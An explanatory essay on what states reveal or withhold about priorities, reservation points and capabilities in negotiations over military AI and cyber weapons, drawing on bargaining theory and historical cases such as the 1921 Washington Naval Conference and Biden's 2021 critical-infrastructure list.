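# Disclosure of preferences in international negotiations over military AI and cyber capabilities

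## What do states disclose, and what do they withhold, in talks on military AI and cyber weapons?

Governments negotiate over military AI and cyber operations in several places, including a United Nations arms convention in Geneva and a permanent UN forum on cyber security in New York. Each delegation has to decide how much to tell the others about what it wants. Suppose one government worries more about foreign intruders in its power grid than about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. If its delegates say so, the other side can offer to leave the grid alone in return for looser limits on autonomous weapons, and both might benefit. But the other side also learns that the grid may be poorly defended and that it can demand large concessions for sparing it. If the delegates keep quiet, they protect that information but may spend years bargaining over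 issues that matter less to them.

### Priorities, reservation points, capabilities and intentions

A party's preference is its ranking of the possible outcomes of a negotiation. Its priority is the weight it gives one issue relative to the others, and its reservation point is the worst deal it would accept. A state's capability is what its forces, models or cyber tools can do, and its intention is what it plans to do with them.

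A delegation's priorities are distinct from its reservation point, which is the value it places on leaving without a deal. Suppose a delegation assigns 70 points to a full pledge against attacks on its grid and 30 to full limits on autonomous weapons, and the points add up. Leaving without a deal is worth 40 points to it, because it can keep hardening its grid and building its own weapons. It would reject a deal that only limited autonomous weapons, but would barely accept a pledge covering three-fifths of its grid, which is worth 42 points. A rival that learns only the delegation's priorities knows which issue to make its offer on. If the rival also learns the reservation point, it can work out the smallest offer the delegation would accept.

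A cyber capability often depends on an exploit, a working method of using a software flaw, which loses its value once someone fixes the flaw. The examples in this table are invented.

| What a state might disclose | Military AI | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Limits on autonomous weapons matter more to it than rules on AI in intelligence work | Protecting its power grid matters more to it than stopping the theft of trade secrets |
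| Reservation point | It will sign a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, but no text that also covers missile defence | It will sign a pledge to spare power grids in peacetime, but none that forbids espionage |
| Capability | Its drones can find and attack vehicles after losing radio contact | It has an exploit for the controllers in a rival's substations |
| Intention | It will keep AI out of any decision to launch nuclear weapons | It will not use the exploit unless the rival attacks first |

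Governments talk most readily about their intentions and general principles. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making, as Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Such a declaration is easy to make, and a later government can change the plan.

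States tend to disclose their capabilities in general terms and withhold the details. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations, published *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* to explain how it works. The accompanying UK government press release called the operations "accountable, precise and calibrated". The paper said that British hackers had acted against militants, state-backed disinformation and election interference, but it avoided specifics, as National Technology News observed in *GCHQ acknowledges UK offensive hacking operations for the first time*. States can also become less open over time. In October 2014 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff released a cyber doctrine that they had issued internally the year before, and FCW's *New cyber doctrine shows more offense, transparency* (2014) described it as unusually candid about attack. The December 2022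 revision is unclassified, but only holders of Defense Department access cards can read it, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’*.

States almost never disclose their reservation points, so outsiders infer them from votes and vetoes. The talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons show how little can be learned this way. The convention's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led a push for a binding protocol. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The delegates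 gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. An observer can conclude that in 2026 the United States and Russia could accept a mandate that left this question open. It is much harder to say whether either would ever accept a binding text, because a refusal may mark a state's true limit or may be a bid for better terms, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

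States disclose their priorities only in part. At the first substantive meeting of the UN's cyber forum, in July 2026, the EU, Germany and Thailand were among those that called ransomware the most acute threat. Other delegations spoke of attacks on energy, healthcare, water and subsea cables, according to the meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (ICTs are information and communication technologies). None of these speakers had to say what they would give up for safer hospitals. Autonomous weapons are discussed separately, in Geneva, so neither forum is a natural place for states to compare their priorities on power grids and weapons. That comparison would fit better in a two-party channel, of the kind the United States and China used in 2026, where the parties can trade concessions across subjects.

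### Statements that cost nothing, and statements a listener can check

All four kinds of fact begin as private information, which is relevant to the bargain and known to one party but not the other. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) sets out the standard model of how such information is communicated. A sender knows its type, *t*, which stands for whatever it alone knows, and sends a signal, *s*. A receiver who cannot see *t* then takes an action, *a*. Each side's payoff, *u(t, s, a)*, may depend on all three.

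In a negotiation, cheap talk is a statement that the listener cannot check directly and that does not itself affect either side's payoff. The payoffs depend on the truth and on what the listener does in response. A state can say "The grid is our main concern" just as easily whether or not it is true.

Such statements can still have value. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that talk affects payoffs indirectly, through people's responses to it. A misinformed listener may act in a way that hurts the speaker too. For example, a delegation that falsely claims that the power grid is its top priority could end up making concessions on weapons it cares about a great deal in exchange for a grid pledge it hardly wants.

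Verifiable disclosure is at the other end of the scale. In Sobel's definition, each type has a signal that only that type can send. For example, a state can let foreign observers watch its drone complete a course with the radio switched off, which a state without such a drone could not do. A model by the economist Kartik falls between the two ends. In it, the sender can misrepresent its type but incurs a penalty for doing so. Senders therefore inflate their language, almost always claiming to be a higher type than they would claim if the receiver knew the truth. Most diplomatic statements probably belong in this middle range, since being caught lying hurts a government in later talks.

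A state can demonstrate a capability, though doing so may give the capability away. Its priorities are what other negotiators most need to learn, but they are the hardest to prove because inspectors cannot observe them.

### What counts as military AI, and what counts as a cyber attack

UNODA, the UN disarmament office, acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that there is no universally agreed definition of artificial intelligence. States also disagree on what counts as "military". In some countries the armed forces police borders, fight organised crime and deliver disaster relief, while in others they do little besides prepare for war. Persi Paoli and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting uses into categories, including command and control, intelligence, logistics, training, and back-office work such as recruitment and procurement. Another category, advanced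 autonomy, includes both drones that can operate without a communications link and AI that strengthens offensive cyber tools, so military AI and cyber capabilities overlap as subjects of negotiation.

*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that the question is whether particular uses are acceptable, and that asking about AI in general leads nowhere. It treats software that processes intelligence or recommends targets separately from software inside a weapon. In negotiations, a delegation reveals far more to its rival by asking for limits on software that nominates targets than by asking for "limits on military AI", which reveals almost nothing. The more specific request may also reveal which of the rival's systems the delegation fears.

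The US military defines offensive cyber operations as those "intended to project power by the application of ...", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, whereas defensive operations protect one's own or friendly networks. US doctrine describes attacks that "degrade, disrupt, or destroy" a target's operation or availability, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine*. In *The Ethics of Offensive Cyber*, Devanny (2020) gives examples ranging from knocking a website offline to shutting down a power grid or undermining an adversary's air defences. Spying is hard to classify because an intruder who copies files from a utility's network destroys nothing, but might later use the same access to cut off the power. The utility's engineers cannot easily tell which purpose the intruder has.

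They may not know who the intruder was either. Attribution, which means establishing who was responsible for a cyber operation, takes more than tracing the attack to a computer, because the person at the keyboard may have worked for a government, a criminal gang, or a gang that a government tolerates.

### Limiting forces and reducing misunderstanding

Arms control limits states' forces or how they use them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines it as agreements to control the "research, development, production, fielding, or employment" of weapons, their features or their delivery systems. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to a technology, the landmine ban forbids a weapon outright, New START capped the number of weapons, and other agreements govern only how armies may use the weapons they have.

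A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the missile-launch notices that Russia kept sending to the United States after invading Ukraine, which did not require Russia to give up any missiles. The paper uses the term somewhat more broadly, to include voluntary limits on behaviour or capabilities, which blurs the line with arms control. Legal force does not separate the two either, since Lamberth and Scharre count informal and even tacit restraint as arms control. The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about disclosure because a limit on forces requires evidence about those forces, while a hotline requires only a telephone number and someone to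 answer it. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and other regional bodies have already adopted confidence-building measures for cyberspace, according to SWP's *Multilateral cooperation and confidence-building in cyberspace*, and the UN forum has a directory of national points of contact.

Software does not supply evidence about a state's forces in the way that missiles do, which inspectors can count and whose silos satellites can photograph. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, even though the worry was the nuclear warhead, because a rule against only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. With AI, the worry is the code. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one, and although a vehicle's sensors may be visible, its algorithm may not be. A state can also update its software after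 the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile. Lamberth and Scharre suggest borrowing the Cold War method and, for instance, banning all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. That would be easier to check, but every party would also have to give up drones it had no objection to.

Exploits are even harder to declare credibly. An exploit may be a file that its owner can easily copy and store anywhere, so a declared total would mean very little. To prove that an exploit exists, a state usually has to show how it works, which lets the other side fix the flaw.

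### Who hears a disclosure

A delegation speaking to its rival is usually also addressing its allies, its legislature, companies, voters and the press. Allies listen for signs that it might trade away something they depend on. Shoker and colleagues note that even allies are sometimes reluctant to exchange information that reveals how a military system works. The legislature may have to approve a treaty, and confidence-building measures appeal to American governments partly because they do not need the consent of Congress. Companies have a stake because they, more than defence ministries, build the most advanced AI models, and because software firms fix the flaws that exploits depend on.

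Diplomats try to keep these audiences apart. On 28 October 2026 the officials preparing the Geneva conference began closed-door consultations with national missions on a mandate for autonomous weapons talks. The next day 163 countries voted publicly for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. States also argue over who may attend. At the cyber forum some governments objected to accrediting outside organisations, and others complained that the objections shut out expertise.

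States face at least two problems in all talks on military AI and cyber weapons. The first is that a statement about what a state wants can reveal what it can do or where it is weak, and the openness that would prove compliance with a deal may also help an enemy in war. The second is deciding who should hear an offer. A concession that a delegate could safely float in private may become impossible once voters or allies hear of it, but a promise made only in private is easier to drop.

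The last is deniability, which is most acute in the cyber case. According to UNIDIR, delegations at the July 2026 meeting complained of states using proxies for plausible deniability. A cyber operation is deniable when nobody can identify its sponsor confidently enough for others to act. A government that has told a rival how much its own power grid matters, and later finds an intruder there, may never learn whether the rival used that information.

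## Why do states hide their priorities, and when are they believed?

Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating over AI in nuclear command and cyber attacks on power grids. They want opposite terms on both subjects, and each can get any share of what it wants on each subject, from none to all. A assigns 8 points to favourable terms on nuclear command and 2 to those on grids. B assigns 3 to nuclear command and 7 to grids.

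If neither delegate knows the other's weights, they may meet halfway on both subjects. A then gets 4 + 1 = 5 points, and B gets 1.5 + 3.5 = 5. If A instead takes nuclear command and B takes grids, A gets 8 and B gets 7. To find that trade, each only needs to learn which subject the other cares about more.

If B reveals its weights while A keeps quiet, and both know they will fall back on the even split if the talks fail, A can work out that B will accept anything worth at least 5 points. In this case, by revealing its priorities, B also reveals its reservation point. A demands all of nuclear command and two-sevenths of the grid issue, for example by leaving some of B's substations out of the pledge. B keeps five-sevenths of 7, or 5 points, which is what it would get by walking away. A gets 8 + 4/7, or about 8.6, and so takes all of the gain from a deal that B's honesty made possible. A's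 extra demand is also wasteful, because B loses 2 points and A gains only about 0.6.

### Why exaggeration is tempting

If A believes whatever weights B announces and makes the offer that suits A best, B would do better to lie, up to a point.

| Weights B announces (nuclear command, grids) | What A offers | A gets | B really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 (the truth) | A takes nuclear command and 2/7 of grids | 8.6 | 5 |
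| 5 and 5 | A takes nuclear command, B takes grids | 8 | 7 |
| 6 and 4 | A takes 5/6 of nuclear command, B takes the rest and all of grids | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 9 and 1 | A takes grids and 4/9 of nuclear command | 5.6 | 1.7 |

When B pretends to care about nuclear command, A thinks B is giving up more by consenting and concedes more in return. In the last row, though, B has claimed to want nuclear command even more than A does. A therefore decides to take grids and offers B nuclear command, which B must refuse or admit the lie. B would gain the most by claiming a ratio just below A's own ratio of 8 to 2, but B doesn't know that ratio because A has the same reasons to hide it.

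Negotiators create value by being open about what they need, but a counterpart trying to claim value can exploit that openness. The negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius called this the negotiator's dilemma. Bluffing and exaggeration protect a negotiator from exploitation but make joint gains harder to find. If both sides exaggerate far enough, each will conclude that the other wants the same things in the same proportions, and neither will see a trade. *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations* (Bac, 2001) models negotiations in which parties can make misleading offers of this kind. In the model, early rounds may end in impasse, and the parties put more effort into creating value as the deadline approaches.

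States may have reason to hide even their desire for an arms control agreement. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow must worry that if they look eager, the other side will demand concessions in an unrelated political dispute in return for an agreement. It gives the example of the crisis hotline between the United States and China. The more the Americans stress the hotline's importance, the better China can signal its resolve in a dispute by not answering.

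### Fearon's explanation for war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states that would both lose by fighting don't tell each other what they would fight for. In his example, two states are dividing $100. The winner of a war would take all of it, but fighting would cost each state $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. But if each is privately certain of victory, each expects $80, and no division can satisfy both.

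They could clear this up by comparing what they know, but each also wants a good share of the $100. Fearon modelled the problem with a single issue in dispute. B announces how strongly it feels, A decides how much to take, and B then either accepts the loss or fights. If A took less whenever B sounded determined, every B would sound determined, including those that would never fight, and A would learn nothing from the announcement. In equilibrium, A therefore makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent.

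In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted the warnings because Russia would have had reason to say the same if it were bluffing. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

States also have reasons to understate their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia made no real concessions. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected the Russian estimate by talking. The Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to do so.

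Words alone are less convincing than actions that an irresolute state would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops or making a public commitment that voters would punish it for dropping. These actions can also bring on the war that the talks were supposed to prevent.

### What the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in one simple setting, no negotiating procedure can fully solve the problem of hidden priorities.

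In their setting a seller owns one indivisible object and a single buyer may want it. Each knows privately what the object is worth to it. The two values are independent of each other and come from continuous ranges that both parties know. The ranges overlap, so neither can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit them both. Each party cares only about its expected gain, measured in money. The theorem says that no procedure can meet all of these conditions at once:

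- Each party does best by acting on its true value, given that the other does so too.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Suppose both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. The best procedure that meets the other three conditions produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Half of all pairs would gain from a sale, but only about 28% of all pairs make one. The missed sales are those that would have benefited the parties least, so the parties still capture about 84% of the total benefit.

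For states, the seller might be a government that could give up some kind of cyber operation, and the buyer a rival willing to compensate it. The theorem implies that they will sometimes miss a deal that would have suited them both, even with a skilled mediator, but not that agreement is unlikely. If both sides know that the least the buyer might value the object is more than the most the seller might, both will always accept a fixed price between those two values. Two nuclear powers that are both sure to gain from a hotline may be in that position.

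The theorem's other assumptions fit states loosely. The proof needs the parties' values to be independent, but rivals' values are often related. For example, news of a vulnerability in a common type of grid equipment alarms everyone who uses it. The theorem also assumes payment in money, but states seldom pay each other cash for arms limits. They offer concessions on other issues instead, and how much each side values those concessions is also private. Finally, the theorem assumes that the parties will carry out whatever the procedure decides, but no court can force a state to do so as it could a buyer or seller.

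### The Washington Naval Conference

In 1921 one government learned another's fallback position in the middle of a negotiation. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Naval Conference on 12 November (U.S. Naval Institute) with a proposal to scrap dozens of capital ships and stop building new ones, leaving the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan wanted 10:7 against the United States. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference would shape, and might decide, a war in the Pacific, according to *United States Cryptologic History*, a National Security Agency (NSA) study.

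The Black Chamber, a small American codebreaking bureau run by Herbert Yardley, was reading Japan's diplomatic cables. On 28 November it intercepted Tokyo's instructions to its delegates. They were to avoid a clash and seek 10:7, then fall back to 10:6.5. If that failed, they could accept 10:6, as long as Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers reduced or froze their Pacific fortifications. Tokyo hoped to avoid accepting 10:6 without those conditions. The Americans held out, and in December Japan accepted 10:6 with the *Mutsu* and a freeze on fortifications.

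Official accounts tend to give the codebreakers much of the credit. An NSA article says the United States "out-negotiated the Japanese" thanks to Yardley's bureau. The U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* series reports that the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages, and that knowing the lowest ratio Japan would accept put the Americans in a powerful position.

The dates make this hard to accept in full. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, a master's thesis (Markle, 1985), traced the decrypts cable by cable. Hughes proposed 10:6 on the opening day, before the Japanese had even set guidelines for a ratio. On 27 November, the day before the interception, he told his ambassador in Tokyo, Charles Warren, that he would stand by that proposal. The most specific cable the bureau had from Tokyo by then, dated 19 November, listed bargaining positions from 10:7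 up to 10:7.5, which gave little sign that Japan would retreat.

Hughes also had other ways of learning that Japan would compromise. Warren had reported by 23 November that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement and would probably not back its chief delegate, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, if he took an extreme position. Kato told reporters on 17 November that Japan should have "slightly greater than sixty per cent." According to the *Cryptologic History*, the New York Times guessed the lowest ratio Japan would accept. The *History* concludes that the decrypts helped force Japan to accept a lower ratio, but that the same ratio might have emerged without them. Markle goes further, arguing that the decrypts confirmed a position Hughes had already taken.

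Markle's main evidence, that Hughes never changed course, is weaker than it looks. Hughes would have held firm after reading the decrypts even if he would otherwise have settled for 10:6.5, so the record doesn't show what he would have done without them. Still, it seems likely that the intercepted fallback mostly gave Hughes confidence in a demand he was already making.

The decrypts also revealed Japan's priorities, which may have been more useful to Hughes than the fallback position. Tokyo cared at least as much about American bases in Guam and the Philippines as about the ratio. On 1 December Kato told the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that rumours of vast American spending on those islands alarmed the Japanese public. But Senators Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood had already told the American delegation that Congress would not pay for the Navy's plans. Hughes could therefore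 get his ratio by giving up bases that were unlikely to be funded. If Kato did not know how Congress felt, he accepted the ratio in return for a promise that the United States would probably have kept anyway.

In January the delegates argued over which islands the freeze would cover. At least ten decrypted cables from this stage urged Tokyo to accept the American and British terms, and in one, dated 17 January, Kato set out the other side's case. Hughes then asked for the freeze to cover Okinawa as well. Tokyo agreed in return for including the American-held Aleutian Islands. The codebreakers probably mattered more here than in the dispute over the ratio, because no newspaper or ambassador could have shown Hughes so clearly that Kato was already arguing for concessions.

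A state whose reservation point has leaked can still gain from a deal if its rival also badly wants one, as Japan did at the Washington Conference. Kato warned Tokyo that an unrestricted naval race would leave Japan's fleet below the 60% it was resisting. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, and the *Cryptologic History* judges that Japan did better in naval matters than either of the others.

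At the London Naval Conference of 1930, British codebreakers read the traffic of the American, Japanese, French and Italian delegations. Britain's chief negotiator, Robert Craigie, used the intercepts to design a compromise on heavy cruisers. The United States could have 18 and Japan 12, but the Americans would not start building their last three until the end of the treaty period. This gave Japan nearly the 70% ratio it wanted in practice, while keeping the formal ratio lower. The *Cryptologic History* calls the result a triumph for Britain that also served Japanese interests. Craigie could find a deal acceptable to both sides because he had learned their limits. To find one themselves, the parties would have had to disclose those limits honestly.

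### How a false claim can lose the issue that matters

Announcements in Fearon's model are uninformative partly because states negotiate over only one issue, so a state gives up nothing by exaggerating. Trager (2011), in *Multidimensional Diplomacy*, showed that this result changes when there are two issues. There is still no direct penalty for making a false claim, but a state that claims to care about both issues may lose the one it really wants.

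In the game, two states dispute two issues, and each state privately knows whether it places a high or low value on each issue. One state, the claimant, first says which issues it would fight for. The other, the target, then concedes both, one or neither. Finally, the claimant chooses between peace and war or, in a version that fits arms talks better, between signing the deal on offer and walking out.

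An earlier draft, Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010), gives a numerical example. Each side values peace at 50 if it gets everything it wants, and values war at 20. Losing an issue reduces the value of peace by 5 if the state cares little about it. If the state cares a lot, the reduction is 35 for the claimant and 15 for the target. Each state has a 40% chance of caring little about any given issue. The claimant will fight over an issue it cares a lot about, because peace without it is worth at most 50 − 35 = 15, which is less than war. It won't fight over two minor issues, because losing both still leaves it with 40.

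Suppose a claimant cares a lot about power grids and little about nuclear command. If it says so, the target believes it, concedes on grids and keeps its own terms on nuclear command. The claimant gets 50 − 5 = 45.

Suppose instead it says it will fight for both. The target now sees little point in a partial concession, so it either gives way on both issues or stands firm on both. It stands firm if it cares a lot about both, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The claimant therefore has a 64% chance of getting all it wants and a 36% chance of having to fight for its grid. On average that is worth 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2, which is less than the 45 it gets by telling the truth.

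A claimant that cares little about either issue will still bluff. If the target refuses everything, this claimant backs down and keeps 40 points, so claiming both issues is worth 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 40 = 46.4 to it, while pretending to care about one is worth only 45. The target therefore can't fully trust a claim to both. When it hears one, its estimate of the chance that the claimant really would fight for both rises from 36% to 69%. When it hears "only grids", it knows the statement is true. Trager proves that some bluffing remains in every equilibrium of the game, so the target never learns everything from talk.

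The claim "only grids" is believable because it includes an admission that gives up the state's chance of winning on nuclear command. Trager sees the same logic in John F. Kennedy's meeting with Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961. Kennedy set Laos aside ("We are not now talking about Laos"), which made it easier to believe that he would not yield on Berlin.

### Rankings without weights

Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh's *Comparative Cheap Talk* (2007) examines a related case, in which an expert wants every item to look good. The expert can't credibly praise any one item but can often rank them credibly, because moving one up the list means moving another down. Trager points out that this model differs from crisis bargaining because one party talks and the other acts, whereas in a dispute both sides have secrets and both can act.

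The example of A and B suggests why a ranking might also be safer to give. Suppose B says only that it cares more about grids than about nuclear command. A knows that B's points add up to 10, so grids are worth between 5 and 10 points to B. Whatever the exact value, B will accept the plain swap, in which A takes nuclear command and B takes grids, because B gets at least the 5 points it would have from an even split. But B will refuse to give A two-sevenths of the grid issue as well if it values grids at less than 7 points.

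If A thinks every value between 5 and 10 is equally likely, it sees a 40% chance that B will refuse the greedy demand. That demand is worth 0.6 × 8.6 + 0.4 × 5, or about 7.1, to A, while the swap is worth a certain 8. A therefore proposes the swap, and B gets 7 points instead of the 5 it would have got under full disclosure. B also has no reason to misreport the order of its priorities, since that would only bring it offers on the wrong subject. B is protected only while A is uncertain of the weight. If A learns from an intercepted cable that the weight is 7, it can go back to asking for the slice.

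Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein (2007) took the idea further by linking many similar decisions. In their procedure, a party must claim each preference about as often as it could be expected to hold it, so it can't call everything vital. A delegation that can call only two of ten items essential has to choose them with care. As the number of decisions grows, the outcome approaches what full honesty would produce. Two states rarely negotiate dozens of comparable issues at once, so this is more useful as a principle than as a template.

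### What a larger demand shows

Sometimes the parties differ only over how much one of them will concede. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) found that a bigger demand can then be informative if two conditions hold. Both sides must share the benefit of avoiding war, so that a compromise is worth having, and the other side must be less likely to accept the bigger demand even when it believes the threat behind it. Asking for more then means giving up a better chance of a moderate concession, which only a state that really needs more would do. In Fearon's model, by contrast, the state making the demand pushes the other down to its reservation point, so a compromise brings the weaker state no benefit that it could lose by exaggerating.

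In February 1991 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and the rest of Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on two days for the city and seven for the whole country, which was too fast for Iraq to take its equipment. The Americans could have accepted Iraq's offer if they had wanted only a withdrawal. By refusing it, they showed that they also wanted to weaken the Iraqi army.

A compromise offer can reveal weakness, because the other side learns that the state might settle for even less. According to Trager, states still make such offers when they think a maximum demand would probably fail and leave them with nothing.

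States may also find it easier to talk honestly about what they want than about how hard they would fight for it. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* replaces the usual uncertainty about the costs of war with uncertainty about which policy the other side prefers. In that model, cheap talk before bargaining can prevent a war, and the article concludes that communicating preferences is a major purpose of diplomacy. That is encouraging for arms talks, where a delegation often doesn't know which of several possible rules its rival prefers.

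### When talk about priorities fails

All of these results require that both sides can gain from understanding each other. *Multidimentional Cheap Talk* proves that, for a broad class of cases, a speaker can convey nothing once its interests differ too much from the listener's, and that adding more issues does not help. Putting AI and cyber weapons on the same agenda therefore won't make governments' statements credible to each other if each sees any gain for the other as a loss.

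A single dominant issue causes similar problems. If A and B both assigned 8 points to grids and 2 to nuclear command, they could not both gain by trading one issue for the other, and each would want to overstate its resolve on grids, much as in Fearon's model. If everyone knows that a state cares only about its grid, the state also gains little credibility by conceding nuclear command, because it would not have fought for nuclear command anyway.

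Trager's result weakens when the claimant thinks the target will probably give way on an issue. The claimant then has less to lose by asking for everything, so its statements become less precise, which can make war more likely. In one of Trager's examples, the risk of conflict falls at first as the target becomes more likely to yield on one of the issues, then jumps from below 40% to above 60% when the claimant starts distinguishing less clearly between its claims. In the model, the two issues are also unrelated. When issues are similar, a state that gives way on one may look ready to give way on the other. AI-assisted hacking tools and ordinary cyber operations are similar enough for this to be a risk.

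The belief that offering a compromise shows weakness can sustain itself. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that an offer to link issues may look like a sign of weakness. Trager agrees that a claimant will never offer a compromise if it knows the target reads every such offer this way. The target then never sees an offer that would prove it wrong. Two suspicious governments could go on like this for years without either making a mistake it could detect.

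The advantage of striking first also limits what talk can do. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modelled two governments that would each rather not arm but will arm if they expect the other to. Even a very small chance that the other side is truly aggressive can make an arms race certain, because each government arms for fear that the other will. If aggressive governments are rare enough, cheap talk can bring the probability of a race close to zero. But talk is useless when each side would attack even if it expected the other to hold back. The model also allows for deception, and Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of British strength without intending to respect it.

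A state that knows what its rival wants still cannot be sure the rival will keep its word. Fearon treats this commitment problem as a separate cause of war, which can arise even when states have no secrets from each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of his explanations to a race for superintelligent AI and presents the commitment problem as the greater danger. If B expects A to become far stronger within a few years, B may believe everything A says about its priorities today and still doubt that A will honour the trade once A no longer needs B's consent.

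## What does a stated priority reveal about capabilities?

If a government refuses to limit cyber attacks on power grids, its rival will wonder why, even if the government says nothing about its own cyber tools. One possible reason is that it has a tool it wants to keep.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the refusal should change the rival's estimate. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the state has a working tool against power grids. It also believes that states with such a tool refuse grid limits 80% of the time, and that states without one refuse 20% of the time. Out of 100 such states, 30 have the tool, and 24 of those refuse. Of the 70 without it, 14 refuse. So 24 of the 38 states that refuse have the tool, and the rival's estimate rises from 30% to about 63%. Agreement would lower the estimate to about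 10%, because only 6 of the 62 states that agree have the tool.

If both kinds of state refuse equally often, the estimate stays at 30%, so a state with the tool would like states without it to refuse as well. Some of them may be glad to, since a rival that suspects them of having a tool may treat them more carefully. But if every state refuses 80% of the time, only 20 of the 100 negotiations produce a limit, instead of 62.

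In practice, the rival has to guess the refusal rates. Governments refuse limits for many reasons, including doubts that the other side will comply, and the more weight the rival gives to those reasons, the less it learns from a refusal. With rates of 60% and 40%, a refusal raises the estimate only to 39%. But the rival can learn more from several refusals. If the same state also refuses to ban planting dormant code in foreign grids, the original rates apply to both refusals, and the tool is the only thing linking them, the estimate reaches 87%.

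A state's priorities suggest that it is strong in the capabilities it resists limiting and weak where it asks for protection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites work by John D. Maurer showing that during the Cold War the United States favoured limits on the kinds of arms in which the Soviet Union had the advantage. A Soviet analyst could have inferred from the American proposals where the Americans felt behind. Requests for protection are harder to interpret, because a state may ask others not to attack its power grid simply because everyone needs electricity. The request is evidence of a poorly defended grid only to the extent that states with poorly defended grids make it more often than states with well-defended ones.

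### The list of sixteen sectors

In June 2021, soon after suspected Russian criminals launched ransomware attacks on the Colonial Pipeline and the meat company JBS, Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva. Biden told reporters afterwards that he had given Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack "by cyber or any other means" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference*, 2021). He was open about American priorities, which he said he wanted Putin to hear directly from him, but vague about capabilities. He said Putin knew that American cyber power was significant but "doesn't know exactly what it is".

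Biden also got a disclosure from Putin in return. He asked how Putin would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and by Biden's account Putin said it would matter. Biden repeated the answer to the press that evening.

Critics said Biden had given Russia a target list. Rebecca Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute told Fox News that he was "telling Russia what is most valuable to you", and Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation spoke of painting a target on the 16 sectors.

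The sectors were already public, however. *Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21)*, hosted by FEMA and issued by Barack Obama in February 2013, identified 16 critical sectors, and the US cybersecurity agency had published them. The directive's text describes energy and communications as "uniquely critical" (GovInfo, 2013). The list was broad, ranging from dams and nuclear sites to food, finance and "commercial facilities" (The Washington Times, 2021). According to Verdict, attacks tied to Russian hacking groups had hit at least four of the sectors since Biden's election the previous November: energy, food and agriculture, government facilities, and information technology. Biden would presumably have given Putin the same 16 names whichever sectors were poorly defended, so Putin could learn very little from them about American weaknesses.

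This reply does not address Heinrichs's other complaint, that Russia would think it could attack anything not on the list without serious consequences. The list did reveal something about US intentions, because it suggested which attacks Washington would treat as most serious. OODA Loop's *Biden Threw the Cyber Gauntlet Be Careful What You Wish For* (2021) doubted that even this would matter much, since earlier sanctions and indictments had not deterred Russia. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Response to Cyberattacks* noted that attackers struck Kaseya, a supplier of IT management software, around the Fourth of July. Information technology was on the list, so the attack is some evidence that the list failed to protect what it covered, but not that it helped anyone choose a target.

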